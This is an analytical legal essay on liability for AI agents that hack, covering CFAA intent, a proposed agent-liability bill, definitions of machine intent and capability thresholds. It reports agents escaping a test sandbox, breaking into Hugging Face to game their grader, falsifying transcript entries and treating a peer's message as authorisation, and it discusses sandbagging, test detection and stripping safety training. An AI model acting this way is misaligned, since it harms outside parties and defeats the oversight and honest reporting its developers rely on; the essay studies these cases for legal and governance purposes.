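Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI governance lawyer, disagrees with Bailey. He told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could claim it did not know its agents might behave this way. He argued that after a second, third or fourth incident, a company knows what its product can do, so another hack would be "at a minimum knowing". He accepted that applying the CFAA could still be complicated.

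There is plenty of evidence that OpenAI knew of a danger. US courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn on the job, so the observations from late May would probably count against OpenAI. In a civil suit filed in November, California alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). By the autumn, every large AI company also knew about the Hugging Face incident.

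But knowing that agents sometimes break into computers is different from knowing that an agent is breaking into one now. Suppose a developer runs half a million agent tasks a month, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in a break-in. The chance of at least one break-in that month is above 99%, so the developer can be practically certain that one will happen, yet just as confident that any particular task won't cause one. Similarly, a firm that builds skyscrapers can predict that some workers will die over the years, but prosecutors do not charge it with knowingly killing them.

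The Act's wording is another obstacle for Kajunju. In 1986, Congress changed the mental element for obtaining information from "knowingly" to "intentionally", to focus on people who clearly meant to enter someone else's files. Even a developer that knew a break-in was coming could say it had not wanted one and had tried to prevent it.

Kajunju's argument works much better for recklessness. A developer that has seen its agents escape, understands why, and starts the same test again without better controls is consciously disregarding a serious risk. Repetition also makes negligence easier to prove, because a careful company would have learned from the earlier incidents. But the CFAA doesn't punish recklessness or negligence unless somebody first intended the access.

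Congress could remove that requirement for everyone, but the strict mental element that lets AI developers escape a charge also protects security researchers and companies that crawl the web. Security specialists have long criticised the CFAA as too broad, and Bailey himself helped to develop the policy that moved the Justice Department away from prosecuting good-faith security research. A researcher who scans the internet for vulnerable machines knows that the scan may go further than some owner allows. If recklessness about access were a crime, that researcher would depend on prosecutors' restraint, as would a company whose web crawler strayed into a private area.

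### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Two senators have proposed lowering the requirement only for AI agents. Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA to make the operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, with different standards for the two groups. Graham (2026) reported on the bill on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.

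For operators, who run the agents, the standard is recklessness, but accounts of the bill differ on how much an operator must know. Hawley's announcement described liability for users who deploy an agent recklessly, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). In 葉's summary, an operator is liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A company that ignored an earlier escape could be guilty under the first account, but under the second, prosecutors would have to prove that it knew its agent would cause harm, which is much the same problem they face now. Recklessness is also hard to define for an agent, since the usual definition requires someone to be conscious of a risk and disregard it.

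Under the standard 葉 describes, a developer would be liable if it both failed to set up reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could act against operators and developers, including for attempts and conspiracies. Murphy has said that company executives could go to prison.

In Case 2, the researcher would probably not be liable as the operator, because nothing suggested that a request for public figures would lead to a break-in. The developer might be liable, and would have to show that its safeguards, such as a block on using credentials that the user had not supplied, were reasonable for an agent with that ability.

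OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models might be able to hack, since it was testing how well they could, so the argument would be about its safeguards. In its favour, the company had tested the isolated environment, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. It also had a good reason to remove some protections, because the test could not measure a model's hacking ability if the model refused to hack. But a prosecutor could point to the warnings in May and the monitoring that was not running. OpenAI also found afterwards that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran the same test with ChatGPT's instructions and software controls. This figure does not prove negligence, because those controls might have spoiled the measurement. The missing monitoring is stronger evidence of negligence, because reading the agents' reasoning as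 they worked need not have affected the results.

#### Whether the developer rule is still intent-based

The developer rule still refers to a state of mind, but a different one from the present CFAA's. The CFAA requires that the defendant be aware of the facts that made a particular access unauthorised. The bill requires only that the developer knew, or was in a position to know, what its agent could do, even if it neither wanted nor expected a hack.

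Even this requirement would exclude almost none of the largest developers. They test their models for hacking ability and publish many of the results, so proof that a model can hack will usually also show that its developer knew. For them, the rule combines a capability trigger with a duty of reasonable care. The developer's state of mind matters more when a small firm adapts somebody else's model for customer service and has never tested whether it can break into a network. A court would have to decide whether such a firm should have known that it could.

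The phrase "should have known" also removes a legal incentive for developers to test less. If only actual knowledge counted, the companies that measured dangerous abilities most carefully would be the easiest to prosecute.

Unlike most capability triggers, the bill would mainly apply after a hack. It would require nothing of the accountant in Case 4, and it would not require a developer to get approval before release. A developer would still have to think about safeguards in advance, because a court might later judge those safeguards. The rule is therefore best described as a negligence rule with a capability as one of its elements.

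#### Objections to the bill

The bill would allow criminal punishment for something close to ordinary negligence, whereas the *Model Penal Code* requires a gross departure from proper conduct. "Should have known" is a common standard in civil suits for compensation, but it is a low bar for sending someone to prison. Congress could answer much of this objection by keeping the standard for civil claims and requiring recklessness for criminal charges.

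Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. A statute written for "AI agents" would lead to disputes over whether a particular program is one. But a neutral amendment would bring back the danger to security researchers and web crawlers. It may be better to accept some disputes over definition than to lower the mental element for every kind of software.

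Users of open-weight models can remove the safeguards, so a court might find that no safeguards were reasonable for an open model able to hack. The developer rule could then effectively ban publishing such models, although the bill's stated subject is hacking. A court could avoid this by judging the safeguards as they stood at release, but that would do little for people hacked by an altered copy.

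### The Senate hearing

The subcommittee Hawley chairs held its hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Hawley compared agents to other products and argued that if a company makes one recklessly and it shuts down a hospital or a bank, the people who made it should be responsible. Roll Call reported that most of his Republican colleagues on the subcommittee were closer to President Trump's position, stressing competition with China. The Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards and reviews.

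The witnesses looked mainly to measures outside criminal law. Ohm saw a place for criminal law but warned that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit the hacking laws. He pointed to the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices and to state law on compensation for harm, and he encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wanted evaluators to work inside companies during development and wanted companies to preserve their agents' written reasoning. Those records would also help prosecutors show what an agent was doing and when a person could have noticed.

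Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, gave an example closer to Case 1. According to 葉, he described an AI model that had guided an attacker towards a water facility's control network, in an operation with more than 2,800 attempted attacks on login credentials. The present CFAA suits that case well because a person wanted to get in. The existing offence is still useful despite the reports of rogue agents, and a new one would need to leave it intact.

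### Charges and inquiries since July

The FBI declined to comment in July (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). Mills reported that nobody had filed criminal charges by 13 October. The absence of charges is consistent with Bailey's reading of the Act but is weak evidence for it, since federal investigations of companies often take years and prosecutors rarely explain why they have not brought a case.

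State governments have been more active. A coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California then filed a civil suit against the company on 16 November, alleging that its practices are a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

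California avoids the gap in the CFAA by focusing its complaint on OpenAI's decisions before the break-in. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If that is true, even a rule based on what a developer should have known will be hard to enforce, because the best evidence of what it knew is in its own files.

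The Hawley–Murphy bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Even if it becomes law, prosecutors could not use it against anyone for the July break-in, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

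## Whether an AI system's own goals can count as intent

The CFAA fits the July break-in badly because no person at OpenAI intended it. But the agents planned it and wrote down their reasons. Whether their planning matters in law depends on three questions: whether an AI system has goals that an outsider can test for, whether those goals meet a legal definition of intent, and what should follow if they do. Someone could answer yes to the first two and still think only people and companies should face penalties.

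### A test for goals

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention without settling whether machines have minds. For example, if Alice waters her plants but would stop if they were certain to grow anyway, she intends them to grow. More generally, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be at least as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed under it.

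In symbols, let U(a) be the value the agent expects from the action it chose. Let U(b | Y) be the value it would expect from an alternative b if a set of outcomes Y were certain to turn out as they would under a. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if, for some alternative b,

U(a) ≤ U(b | Y)

and no smaller part of Y satisfies the inequality. The second condition excludes irrelevant outcomes. Suppose a donor gives to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax, and would keep the money if any of these benefits were missing. The donor intends all three, but not the newsletter that comes with them.

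The values depend on the agent's own beliefs. If a man is driving to his uncle's house to murder him, and on the way he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle, he did not intend that killing.

Outsiders can rarely see what a real system believes or values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, which is to guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent acts differently. They apply it to an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end as before. Under this test, it had not intended to get the coin, although it had collected one every time in training. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, changed its route.

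The test is less reliable for language models, because changing a prompt to guarantee one outcome can easily change something else. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence, which named the explosive, may have revealed what the model was translating, or may have made it put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful.

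The July break-in was a rough, accidental version of this experiment. According to OpenAI, many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct answer to their task, so the answer alone cannot have been their goal. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The AI classified 97 as interested in the program that would grade them, and about 60 as having this as their main motive. The agents' goal seems to have been a passing grade, and access to Hugging Face was a means to it.

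The experiment was confounded because the agents believed that having seen the answer too early would count against them, which gave them a new reason to interfere with the grading. Rerunning the agents under different conditions would be more informative, but OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so METR could not query it.

### Legal definitions of intent

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law instead. Under Ashton's definition, an agent directly intends a result if:

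- it could have acted otherwise;
- it is able to observe or infer the result;
- its action can cause the result, by its own estimate;
- it aims at the result, or it had another option that it considered less likely to cause the result.

An intended result does not have to be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. Ashton also counts any necessary step towards an intended result as intended. For example, an English court held in 1960 that a man who bribed a mayor had intended to corrupt a public official, even though his goal was to expose corruption.

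Oblique intent covers results that the agent does not aim at but considers almost certain to accompany its action or its success. Ashton's example is a man who puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The bomb may have only a 10% chance of exploding, but the passengers will almost certainly die if his plan works, so he obliquely intends their deaths. Oblique intent roughly corresponds to acting "knowingly" in the *Model Penal Code*.

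Ward and colleagues' definition excludes such side effects. Under this definition, if Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car, he does not intend to destroy the car. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), a companion to Ashton's paper, warns that such a narrow definition can treat unacceptable outcomes as unintended. Ashton expects this to matter a great deal for machines, which are more likely to cause harm as a side effect of pursuing a goal than to aim at causing it.

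### The definitions applied to Case 2

In Case 2, the agent breaks into a website to get the researcher's figures. Suppose it cannot find the figures on the public pages, and it values them at 10 and the effort of breaking in at −1. Breaking in is then worth 9 to the agent, and continuing to read public pages is worth 0. The agent also expects the break-in to crash the website for other visitors, and it values that crash at 0.

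Applying Ward and colleagues' definition means supposing that the agent only reads public pages, guaranteeing one outcome at a time, and checking whether that option becomes worth at least 9.

| Outcome | Value of reading public pages if the outcome is guaranteed | Ward and colleagues | Ashton |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets the figures (end) | 10 | Intended | Directly intended |
| The agent gets into the private files (means) | 10, because the files contain the figures | Intended | Directly intended, as a necessary step |
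| The website crashes (foreseen) | 0 | Not intended | Obliquely intended |

Taken literally, Ashton's last condition would make even the crash directly intended, because reading public pages was less likely to cause it. Ashton defends the condition as reflecting how courts infer aims from actions, but it is too broad as written. A delivery robot that crosses a road knows that a collision is more likely than if it had stayed in the warehouse, and nobody would say it intends to collide with a car.

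The calculation shows that the agent intended to get in, but not that it knew it had no permission. A password from the owner would have served its goal just as well. Lack of permission is a circumstance that a hacker knows about, rather than a result that a hacker aims at. Proving everything the CFAA would require of a human defendant therefore takes evidence of what the agent knew as well as a test of its goals.

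### Judging people by objective standards

Lawyers have proposed four ways of dealing with harm that an agent plans but no person wants. The simplest is to deny that the agent has any intent. Ayres and Balkin take this view of current agents, and would hold the people behind them to an objective standard, the duty of reasonable care. Another of their objective standards is to presume that someone intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions.

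In Case 2, a court would consider whether the developer should have expected the agent to break into websites when it could not find something, and what a careful developer would have done about it. The court would not have to calculate what the agent valued. This approach still works if Ayres and Balkin are wrong about machine minds, because a developer can be careless whether or not its agent has intentions.

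The presumption of intent is more troubling than the duty of care. English law briefly had a similar rule for human defendants after *DPP v Smith*. Ashton explains that the rule was soon reversed because it blurred the distinction between murder and manslaughter. Under such a presumption, a developer who was careless about an agent could be convicted of deliberate hacking.

### Attributing the agent's intent to a company

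US federal courts can convict a company of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee's intent counts as the company's. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that the law could attribute an AI agent's conduct in a similar way. It proposes factors for deciding when to treat that conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the agent a legal person.

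OpenAI's agents meant to get into Hugging Face, and some noted that they lacked permission. A court could attribute that intent and knowledge to OpenAI, which would fill the gap in the CFAA more directly than a duty of care would.

The analogy with employees has weaknesses, however. OpenAI's agents were trying to fool OpenAI's own grader, which is hard to call acting for the company's benefit. It is more like cheating in a company exam than bribing a customer to win the company business. In Case 2, the agent was working for the researcher, who would be the most obvious "employer" despite knowing far less about the agent than its developer does. The rule is also severe, since a court can convict a company for conduct it had forbidden.

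Ashton sees corporate crime as a sign that intent need not belong to a single human mind, but acknowledges the reply that companies are made up of humans who have intentions. Judges have already had to look for a state of mind behind software in a Singapore contract case, *Quoine v B2C2*. A trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at the exchange. The exchange argued that the trades were void because the seller knew the buyers were mistaken. The judges considered what the programmer had known when he wrote the program, found no such knowledge, and let the trades stand. They relied on the program always giving the same output for the same input. Their approach would help little with an agent that devises a break-in its programmers never considered.

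### Giving agents legal duties

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) are concerned about agents that do things on a computer that would be illegal for a human. They propose that the law place duties on agents themselves, without giving them the rights of a legal person, and that developers design agents to refuse to break important laws even when their users ask them to. In Case 2, the agent would have its own duty to stay out of the private files, and breaking in would violate that duty even though neither the researcher nor the developer wanted it.

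A legal duty placed on an AI agent is hard to enforce because the agent has no money or liberty to lose. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) summarises an argument by Shruti Rajagopalan, who notes that the law has recognised non-human persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, for two thousand years. These have always acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have nobody in that role. A duty placed on the agent is therefore most useful as a design standard that regulators enforce against its developer, for example by requiring tests of whether the agent obeys the law under pressure.

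The July incident shows why such tests would be necessary. METR found that the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but that ethical concerns rarely limited what they did. One noted that its task was impossible and its peers were attacking, and concluded, "We should continue." Yet while the group was hacking, one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and another vetoed the idea as social engineering. A few agents refused to join the attack. Training had evidently given the agents some inhibitions that did not work reliably.

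### The human-equivalent test

The human-equivalent test treats an AI system's conduct as criminal if it would have been a crime for a human. California's SB 1047 used a version of this test in its definition of "critical harm". The definition covered a model that acted with limited human oversight and whose conduct "would, if committed by a human, constitute a crime specified in the Penal Code". The crime had to be one "that requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence".

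SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, has a similar clause in its definition of "catastrophic risk". It covers conduct without meaningful human oversight that is "either a cyberattack" or, if a human had committed it, "would constitute the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft". Both definitions concern only very large harms. They describe dangers that developers must plan for and do not make the model criminally liable.

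In Senate testimony quoted by Johnson, Paul Ohm applied the same idea to the July incident by replacing the agents in the reports with OpenAI employees. The substitution vividly shows how serious the conduct was, but it also leads readers to picture an employee who understands what hacking is and knows it is a crime. The dispute is over whether the agents had any equivalent understanding.

Judging a machine by imagining a human in its place gives different results depending on how much of the machine's situation that human shares. Ashton describes the Random Darknet Shopper, a Swiss art project in which a program bought random items from illegal online markets, including ecstasy tablets. A human who read the listing and ordered the tablets would know what they were, but one who picked a catalogue number from a hat would not. The prosecutor dropped the case after concluding that nobody would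 sell or take the drugs, so the case did not settle the question.

A case involving one of OpenAI's agents raises a similar problem. According to OpenAI, the agent first reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. An employee who honestly mistook a colleague's message for the owner's permission might have a defence.

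SB 53 avoids these puzzles for hacking, because a cyberattack counts whatever the state of mind behind it, but they remain for other harms. In California, murder requires malice, which means an intention to kill or a conscious disregard for life. If an agent running a chemical plant killed sixty people through something like gross carelessness, the human equivalent would be manslaughter, which is not on SB 53's list. SB 1047's wording would have covered those deaths. SB 53 also covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user, without comparing its conduct to a human's, but a careless agent can still be under control.

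### Written reasoning as evidence

In an English murder trial, the judge told the jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent. Ashton quotes this to point out that investigators can look inside an algorithm. This is easier in one respect with current agents, because they write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, as they work.

One of OpenAI's agents noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and added, "This is arguably unauthorized." Another wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found many such statements in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, and no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. If an employee had written these notes in a diary, they would be strong evidence that the employee had the awareness the CFAA requires.

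A model's written reasoning is not a complete record of what drives its behavior. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models may differ, but the result is a good reason not to treat harmless-looking reasoning as proof that a model had no harmful intent.

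An incriminating note is better evidence, especially of awareness. If an agent writes that the user authorised only one server, it had that information, whether or not the note affected what it did next. Notes are weaker evidence of purpose, because the reason an agent gives may not be what caused its behaviour. An investigator would want to check the stated purpose against the agent's behaviour, ideally by changing the circumstances, as Ward and colleagues do.

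The records may also be false. Agents in the July incident learned to make their transcripts show one command while the system ran another, and METR found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These alterations were all small and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. The agents did not appear to alter their reasoning, apparently because they thought the grader would not read it. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. In this incident, the agents' reasoning may therefore have been more reliable than the log of their actions.

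There was also far too much text for people to read. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so it analysed them with AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that the model had lied. A defence lawyer could easily challenge a summary produced this way, so a court would need to see the original passages in context.

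Using written reasoning to prove guilt could also make that reasoning less informative. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. A company that expects prosecutors to read its agents' reasoning has a motive to train away the incriminating sentences, or to keep fewer records. In September 2026, US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI about reports that changes to its GPT-6 Astra model had made it harder to audit and more prone to deception. His letter is an allegation, and it does not show that OpenAI made the changes to avoid liability. A law that relied on written reasoning would need to protect it, for example by requiring developers to preserve it and forbidding them to train models to make it look innocent.

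### Whether machine intent would excuse people

The most serious objection to recognising machine intent is that people could use it to escape liability. A developer might argue that it built a useful tool and the agent chose to commit the crime. Existing law could support this argument, because another person's voluntary act can break the chain of causation between a careless act and the harm that follows. If a man carelessly leaves a ladder outside and a burglar uses it, the burglar is usually responsible for the burglary. A court that treated an agent as a voluntary actor might excuse its developer in the same way, leaving nobody to punish.

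But finding intent in an agent need not reduce anyone else's responsibility. When an employee commits a crime for a company, a court can convict both the employee and the company. Ashton argues that a clear definition of machine intent could make it harder for owners to plead ignorance, because they could check what their agents were aiming at. Courts sometimes treat deliberately avoiding knowledge as equivalent to having it, so a developer that chose not to test its agent for a tendency to break into computers, because it feared the answer, would be in a weak legal position.

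Machine intent does not currently help a prosecutor who wants to treat the developer as an accomplice. An accomplice normally has to help someone else commit a crime, and an AI agent cannot legally commit one. Legislators who want to use machine intent would therefore have to specify whose liability it affects. For example, they could allow it as evidence against a company but bar the company from using it as an excuse.

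Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a civil defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute that the system caused the harm or that the harm was foreseeable.

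## How dangerous capabilities are defined and measured in law

A capability trigger depends on a measurement, not on what any person or machine intended. Because nobody can measure a catastrophe before it happens, drafters name the harm they fear, identify a capability that would enable it, choose a test for that capability, set a cut-off score, and attach a duty to any model that reaches that score.

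### From a feared harm to a duty

The table shows the chain for an invented hacking rule and for a real threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

| Step | Invented hacking rule | Anthropic's threshold for automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | Criminals shut down hospitals | AI advances so fast that it threatens international security |
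| Capability | Breaking into a defended network | Doing, or dramatically speeding up, the work of top research teams |
| Test | Attacks on 20 practice networks | The company's assessment of its models and of the pace of progress |
| Cut-off | Success on 10 of the 20 | Replacing all its researchers at a competitive cost, or doubling the rate of AI progress |
| Duty | Guard the model against theft and block hacking requests | Pursue much stronger security, log internal AI development and publish risk reports |

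Even a simple rule, such as one that covers any model able to break into ten practice hospital networks, involves guesswork about both the test and the threshold. The practice networks may be easier to break into than a real hospital's, and a model that breaks into nine of them is hardly safer than one that breaks into ten.

Anthropic defines a competitive cost as one within a factor of five, so if its researchers cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion would qualify. It defines double the rate of progress as two normal years' progress in one year. Because progress compounds, if a normal year multiplies the combined effect of computing power and better algorithms by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81, not 18.

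An earlier version of the policy was ambiguous about what had to double. Readers could have taken it to mean researchers' productivity, which can double without doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic (2026) records in its change log that it clarified the wording in April. If the ambiguity had been in a statute, a court might have had to resolve it, perhaps years later.

The doubling test also requires someone to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without automation, and to separate the effect of automation from that of more staff and more chips. Most of the data needed belongs to the company. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A document dated one day earlier concluded, with some uncertainty, that the company's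 newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed. A forecast gives earlier warning than a test but would make a weak legal trigger, because an enforcer could hardly prove that a company expected a doubling if the company denied it.

The policy has three other thresholds, none of them specifically about hacking. One covers AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge, so it depends on how people use a system as well as what the system can do. The other two concern chemical and biological weapons and have no numerical cut-off. The lower of these applies to systems that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic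 damage.

A tester could measure such help by giving the same planning exercise to two groups of science graduates, only one of which has the new model. The result would depend on what the other group could use. If that group had last year's model, each new model might add only a little help, and none would reach the threshold even as the total help grew. For its higher weapons threshold, which covers novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a fixed comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

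Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make strong arguments for safety and that independent bodies judge them. This may be sensible for a company's own policy, but a legislature that wants to fine developers for breaking a rule must tell them in advance when the rule applies.

A company can also change its thresholds much more easily than a legislature can. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. This lets a company correct mistakes quickly, but also lets it change a threshold it is approaching. Bommasani and colleagues still think company frameworks could help the industry agree on which risks to track and how to measure them, ideally with outside auditors holding every company to the same standard.

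### Why a test shows only a minimum

A fair test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. An agent that breaks into a practice network without help or leaked answers clearly has the ability to do so, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because it may succeed with different prompts, better tools or more time.

Prompting is the easiest thing to change. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Repeated attempts can make a large difference. Suppose an agent gets into a network in 5% of independent attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure, but an attacker who allows 50 has a 92% chance of at least one success. Repetition is less useful for designing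 a weapon, because finding out which design works takes laboratory experiments, whereas a hacker knows immediately which attempt worked. A legal cut-off for hacking would therefore have to specify the number of attempts as well as the score.

techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has found that scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work, is a key factor in advancing what AI can do. AISI used to give agents internet access in some hacking tests because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests and tightened internet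 access before resuming most of them. A more isolated test is safer, but it may reveal less about what an attacker could do.

A model's refusals can also hide its abilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from an open-weight model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200. A test of the original model would have missed abilities hidden by its refusals, even though anyone who downloaded the model could have unlocked them. OpenAI turned off its models' filters in the July hacking tests so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

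A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests and adjust* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could tell when they were being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model that suspects a test may still perform as well as it can, but it might fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, if good results would lead to restrictions that interfere with its goals.

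Testers can look for signs of sandbagging in a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less dependable. Pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Some are weakening faster than Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had expected, according to their technical report on those tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

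Scores can also be too high, because a model may have seen the answers during training or may search for them, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A high score is then weak evidence of the skill the test was meant to measure.

A drafter can allow for hidden ability by setting the cut-off below the dangerous level, but choosing the margin is difficult. Anthropic's first policy included a buffer based on a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024, the company reported that its techniques could not give confident predictions about such a buffer.

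Another approach requires the developer to show that a model lacks the ability, so any doubt counts against the developer. Anthropic's experience suggests that this too becomes harder as models improve. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold, but found that ruling out the ability was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, because it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That comparison is usually easier to make than deciding whether a model can do the work of a research team.

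### Why laws use proxies

Some legal duties apply before test results are available. For example, a law may require a developer to protect a model from theft during training, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives this as the reason governments chose compute thresholds, although a rule based directly on capabilities would be closer to their aim.

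Proxies are also easier to administer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that even imperfect proxies can be simpler to explain and more predictable for companies. A developer can plan for a limit on spending or computing power, but may not know whether its next model will solve 9 or 10 of the hacking tasks.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest comparing possible triggers by when the relevant figure becomes available, how easily people can agree on a way to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. They cite an earlier AI rule in New York that left each company to decide whether it was covered. This approach can fail because many companies conclude that they are exempt.

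### Calculating training compute

Training compute is the most common proxy in AI law. For language models, engineers estimate it with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or fragments of words in its training text. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to improve the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

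For a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the calculation is:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but below the threshold of 10²⁶ used in the United States. President Biden set the American threshold in a 2023 executive order, since rescinded, and California later used it in SB 53. A model trained on the same text would need about 830 billion parameters to reach the American threshold.

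The developer can make this calculation while planning the model. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training will take about 70 days. The company that owns the chips, such as a cloud provider, can check this against its records without seeing the model or its data.

The formula is less reliable for recent training methods. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the estimate should count only that fraction. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, and the computing power that the finished model uses to work on a problem. Brundage and colleagues observe that both have become more important relative to the initial training on text. Developers also train small models on the output of large ones, so a rule has to specify whether the small model's total includes the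 computing power used to produce that output.

Even an exact count of training compute would be a poor measure of some risks. Models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, use very different amounts of compute, and the total does not show who will use a model or for what. Some capable models also now need less compute than these thresholds. The EU Act allows for some error. It presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, but the developer can argue that it does not.

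### Other possible proxies

Lawmakers have several alternatives to compute, each of which tracks something slightly different.

| Proxy | What it tracks | When it is available | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Scale of training | Estimate before training, total afterwards | The owner of the chips |
| Benchmark scores | Performance on set tasks | After at least some training | Anyone with the model and the tasks |
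| Distance behind the frontier | Ability compared with rival models | After training, but changes as rivals improve | Testers with access to the leading models |
| Training cost | Resources spent on a model | Budget before training, accounts afterwards | Auditors with access to the accounts |
| Company revenue | Commercial size and ability to pay for compliance | After each financial year | Auditors and tax authorities |
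| Designation by an official | Whatever criteria the law sets | When the official decides | Courts, if the developer appeals |

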